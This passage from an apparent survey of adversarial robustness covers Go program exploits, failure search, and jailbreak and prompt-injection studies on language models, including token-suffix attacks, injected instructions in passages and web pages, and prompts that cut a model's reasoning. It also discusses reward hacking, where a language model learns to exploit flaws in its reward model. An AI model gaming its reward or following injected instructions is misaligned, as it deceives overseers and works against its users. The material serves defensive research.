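Large contradictions were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after Black played the move the program had recommended. Letting the program search eight times as much reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A method that evolved positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did.

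Search depth matters more for some programs. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, cite later work that found the chess program Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeply. They also tested six language models, which were far less consistent. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of rotated pairs, partly because the models often called legal positions illegal.

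The rules of chess provide another check that doesn't require knowing the best move. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained networks to predict moves from game records, then attacked them by choosing legal moves that made the networks likely to reply with an illegal one. One network, trained on 10 million random games, eventually made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the network predicted as most likely, 67% when the opponent moved at random, and 97% under the attack.

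Consistency checks miss errors that a program makes consistently. A Go program that misjudges a ring of stones equally badly in every orientation would pass a rotation test. Researchers exposed KataGo's error by comparing positions before and after a change that broke the ring but barely affected the score. They knew to try this only because they had already found the weakness.

### Turning failures into training

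A developer can train the agent on the situations a search finds. However, a search for low rewards alone will favour impossible tasks, which teach the agent nothing. Searching for high regret, the gap between a perfect agent's reward and the agent's own, avoids this problem. Suppose an agent earns 0 in a maze with no exit, 0.3 in a hard maze and 0.9 in an easy one, and a perfect agent would earn 0, 1 and 1. The reward is lowest in the maze with no exit, but the regret is highest in the hard maze, at 0.7.

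PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds this idea into training. One agent designs environments and two others try to solve them. The designer's reward is the second solver's return minus the first's, so it has to build environments that the second can solve and the first cannot. If training reaches an equilibrium, the first solver has the policy

$$\pi \in \arg\min_\pi \max_\theta \bigl[V^\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - V^\theta(\pi)\bigr],$$

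where $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for environment $\theta$. This limits the agent's largest regret in any environment the designer can build. As with other adversarial training, nothing guarantees that neural networks will reach the equilibrium.

Later methods don't need a trained designer. Prioritised level replay generates environments at random and returns most often to those where the agent seems to have the most left to learn. ACCEL, from 2022, also makes small edits to those environments, much as *MADRID* alters football positions. MAESTRO extends the approach to two-player games. Samvelyan shows that the opponent and the environment that each have the highest average regret may not form the worst pair, so MAESTRO chooses them together.

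Samvelyan also used evolutionary search to find prompts that make language models misbehave. This method, Rainbow Teaming, helped test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

All these methods have to estimate regret, and the estimate fails if every available policy shares a weakness. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misevaluate rings. If each served as the reference for the others, their estimated regret in ring positions could be close to zero.

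### Whether the failure would happen in use

A failure found in simulation may depend on a flaw in the simulator, or on events that never happen in the real world. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) raises this concern about generated traffic scenarios, and some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found illustrate it. Their simulator left out the early warnings that real pilots receive, so sudden climbs or descents towards another aircraft are even less likely in reality than in the simulator. In one case, it was also unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

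*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) checked simulated failures on a test track. Of eight runs of two scenarios that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe with a real car, and one ended in a collision with the test pedestrian. In another scenario, rated safe in simulation, the real car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator. Eight runs are too few for a reliable percentage, but the tests show that simulation can find real failures and can't rule them out.

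The estimated rate also depends on the probabilities assigned to ordinary events. Feng's model covered other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that developers still lack sound rules for when to stop testing and how much risk remains. Their models suggest that neither testing selected scenarios nor driving ordinary test miles is always better.

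An accurate failure rate describes only situations that arise by chance. Large rings of stones in danger of capture are so rare in ordinary Go that a correct estimate of how often KataGo loses because of them would have been very low. Yet the cyclic adversary created them on purpose and won most of its games. A developer who expects attackers therefore has to know whether an opponent can cause a failure, and how hard that would be, however rare the failure is in ordinary use.

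## What the Go exploits imply for other capable AI

Few AI systems have faced a search for failures as thorough as the one against KataGo, so researchers use the Go results to predict what such a search would find elsewhere. The argument, which Tseng and colleagues set out most fully, has three premises and a conclusion:

- On average, KataGo plays far better than any human.
- Go is a favourable setting for robustness.
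- KataGo was exploitable anyway, and remained so after several attempts to fix it.
- Developers of other AI systems therefore shouldn't expect capability alone to make them robust.

### Is KataGo really superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about Wang's results, rejects the first premise. It argues that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever the knowledge comes from. If someone used a computer to find a flaw in one of chess champion Magnus Carlsen's openings, then beat him with it, they would still have won the game. By the same reasoning, Pelrine beat KataGo fairly, and a program that loses to a strong amateur isn't superhuman.

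A commenter replied that Wang's team had done something more extreme, like having unlimited access to a simulator of Carlsen and querying it millions of times to develop an attack. If a person beat Carlsen that way, it would be unclear who had really beaten him. This is a good reason not to give Pelrine all the credit, but the program is still vulnerable because other players can now use the exploit too, without a simulator.

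The disagreement is mostly about the word "superhuman". Gleave told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman", and David Wu called strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. The argument depends only on their being superhuman on average, and the evidence for that is strong. As 羊城晚报 recounts, Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to an AI in 2016 and Ke Jie lost 3–0 in 2017, both on equal terms. In 2026, Shin Jin-seo needed two extra stones to beat KataGo.

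### Is Go an easy case?

Tseng and colleagues give several reasons why robustness should be easier in Go than elsewhere. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone attacking a language model can write almost anything. Go is also zero-sum and adversarial, so resisting an attack is part of playing well. In image classification, by contrast, making a model more robust can make it less accurate on ordinary images. The defenders also had a clear first target in the cyclic attack, since people can easily teach a novice to stop it.

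In other ways, Go is a hard case to defend. The adversary has more than a hundred moves in which to steer the game towards a position KataGo misjudges, and one mistake about a large group usually decides the result. KataGo has no option to decline to play or to refer a strange position to a person. Developers of other systems can add such options, as well as separate filters and limits on who may use the system. Nine rounds of adversarial training to make KataGo more robust also left it somewhat weaker at ordinary Go.

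Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. They may be right, but Go isn't easier than those applications in every important respect, so the conclusion needs evidence from the applications themselves.

The Go results prove that a system can be far better than any person on average and still lose most of its games to a strategy that novices can beat. This one example refutes the claim that capability guarantees robustness. The results also suggest that other highly capable systems have serious flaws nobody has found, and that fixing the known ones may leave similar ones in place. They don't show how many flaws a particular language model or robot has, how much effort an attacker would need to find one, or how much harm that flaw would do. A developer can learn this only by attacking that system.

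### Objections to generalising from Go

Wang's adversary played about a million games against networks that never changed during the attack. A company that runs a model on its own servers could notice such activity, limit it, or update the model in the meantime. A similar attack would therefore probably be harder against a closely monitored service than against a model that people can download, which attackers can study for as long as they like. Attackers can also practise on one system and use what they learn against another, as Go players did against the closed program FineArt.

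Another objection is that the flaw may be peculiar to Go programs. It is certainly common among them. In comments on the essay about superhuman Go AIs, Wu reports that MiniGo, another copy of AlphaZero, also badly misjudges rings, and a member of Wang's team says the same of the Chinese program Golaxy. Even a 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo is remarkable for an adversary that a novice can beat. According to the same team member, a player who won that often against the top-ranked human would be among the 250 best in the world.

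However, these programs all have much the same design, so they are closer to one example than to half a dozen. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness. If so, language models, which first learn from human writing, may not share it. But attackers can also fool systems trained without self-play. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that image classifiers surpassed people on a standard test nearly a decade ago and that imperceptible changes to images still fool them. Evidence from many kinds of system therefore supports the general claim, and Go adds a case with an exceptionally capable victim.

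KataGo had to search about 2,400 times as many positions to lower the cyclic adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%. Some people still find this drop reassuring.

The defences did make attacks harder. That can be enough protection when an attack takes more resources than it is worth, but some attackers need to succeed only once. One adversary won 4% of its games against a defended KataGo with deep search, which is a failure in a match. If an attack on some other system worked 4% of the time and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts, unless someone intervened.

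People have blind spots too. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes made to fool image classifiers also influence human perception. We don't know how exploitable Go professionals are by the standard applied to KataGo, because nobody can stop a professional from learning and then play a million games against them. But a professional who lost to the cyclic attack would watch for ring-shaped groups of stones afterwards. KataGo trained on many positions with these groups and still lost to new variations, so being frozen during the attack doesn't fully explain why it differs from a professional.

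### Do larger language models resist attacks better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger language models are more robust. They used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and trained most of them to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. Even the smallest did well on most of these tasks before any attack.

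The main attack adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text. It uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for these tokens, keeps the best one, and repeats. The researchers counted how often the attack made a model misclassify a text it had classified correctly.

Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words.

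Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model and added 200 of the resulting texts to its training data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and below 5% with more rounds. This is more encouraging than KataGo's success against a fixed adversary, because the researchers reran the attack on each trained model. Larger models also needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, though they used more compute.

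When the attacker put the extra tokens near the end of a text instead of at the very end, larger models kept most of their protection, but smaller ones often didn't. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning. Size therefore helped models generalise only when the attack changed slightly.

Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' spending. Let $D$ be the compute the defender spends on adversarial training, and $A$ the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow

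$$A = k D^{s}, \qquad s < 1 .$$

If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. Attackers therefore gain when both sides double their compute. But $k$ was higher for larger models. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates far beyond the evidence, which comes from small classifiers and a single defence, so it is a reason to test larger models but not a reliable forecast.

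### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer. Like giving KataGo more visits, this increases the computation per decision without changing the network. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether the extra computation made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust.

In one set of tests, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage written by an attacker. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally approached zero as the target model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most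 tests where the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. The attacking model could remove any sign of bad intent from a harmful request, which made it unclear whether answering broke the rules. The attack then kept succeeding within a few attempts, however long the victim model reasoned.

The researchers also asked 40 people to find prompts that made o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how much reasoning the model was using. They then tried prompts that had worked at one reasoning level at the other levels.

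| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The most reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts, but the testers still found 20 working prompts at every level.

The arithmetic results look better than those in Go, probably because the tasks differ. The model had been told to ignore the passage, so it could succeed by applying that instruction carefully. KataGo's search relies on a network that misjudges rings, and searching more repeats the error until the search gets close to the capture. Language models can also be made to reason less, and Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this to o1-mini and made it easier to attack. A Go opponent can't reduce KataGo's visits.

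The benefit also depends on what attackers can observe. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate steps. The paper warns that hiding the steps may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract them.

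*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning protects a model most when the parts of an attack resemble its training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. The evidence from Go is mixed. Against versions of KataGo that had trained on rings, sixteen times as much search cut one adversary's win rate from 65% to 27%, but cut another's only from 75% to 56%.

### How much effort defeats today's safeguards?

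Leading language models have become harder to misuse, but unevenly. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every system it had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass (UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). However, the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase (UKTN, *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds*, 2025).

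In July 2026, FAR.AI, the research organisation behind Tseng's Go experiments, compared four leading models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from each with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

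Such a large gap between leading models suggests that robustness depends heavily on how each developer protects its model, not only on how capable the model is. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard includes only defences that some developers already use, so the weaker systems could probably improve without new research. "Held" means only that the testers' attacks failed, and a stronger attack might succeed. Safeguards can also include separate filters, so a system may resist attacks even if the model inside it is easy to fool.

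Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers couldn't fix the problem in Go, there was little near-term prospect of fixing similar problems in chatbots. He was right that they would be hard to eliminate, but some systems have become considerably harder to attack, which is a more hopeful result than his comparison suggested.

### Training against a learned reward

Gleave argues that a developer can create an adversary by accident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, if the reward model scores certain bad answers too highly, training rewards the language model for producing them. The language model then acts as an adversary of the reward model. The reward model usually stays fixed for a while and scores as many answers as the training needs. These conditions seem unrealistic for an outside attacker but are normal in this kind of training.

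Developers limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model $\pi_0$. If $\hat r(y)$ is the score for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta} .$$

Suppose a model can give 1,000 answers, all equally likely at first. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, but gives 2 to one worthless answer. Its average error is only 0.002. A strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) prevents the exploit but also prevents most of the improvement. The trained model gives the worthless answer 0.4% of the time, and the average quality of its answers rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), it gives the worthless answer 99.5% of the time.

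A critic of Gleave's argument replied that developers can collect new human ratings whenever the model finds a flaw in the reward model, and that this kind of training already works well. On this view, a fragile reward model only means that training needs more human feedback. Gleave mostly accepted this for tasks that people can judge. He thought that, at worst, training would move from one flaw to the next and produce a useless model, though probably not a dangerous one. But he suspected that the extra feedback could become very expensive.

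Gleave was more worried about work too complex for people to check, where developers would rely on an AI overseer. If the overseer were wrong, people might not be able to correct it. He suggested that the best answer to his argument might be an overseer that recognises unfamiliar cases and responds "I don't know". Building one would still be difficult, but probably easier than building one that judges every case correctly.

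Some evidence suggests that optimisation finds such gaps. In Zaremba's experiments, the attacking model often succeeded by rewriting requests so that an automatic grader counted the replies as harmful, even though the replies may not have broken the victim's rules. In Go, one of Tseng's adversaries learned to prolong games because of a flaw in how the training setup scored them, though this flaw was in a written rule rather than a learned reward.

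Rando and Tramèr's experiments with poisoned feedback are mixed evidence for Gleave's argument. Some of their language models stayed safe even though the reward model often scored harmful answers higher, so a language model doesn't automatically learn every error in its reward model. But longer training made the attack work with less poisoned data, as we would expect if the argument is right.
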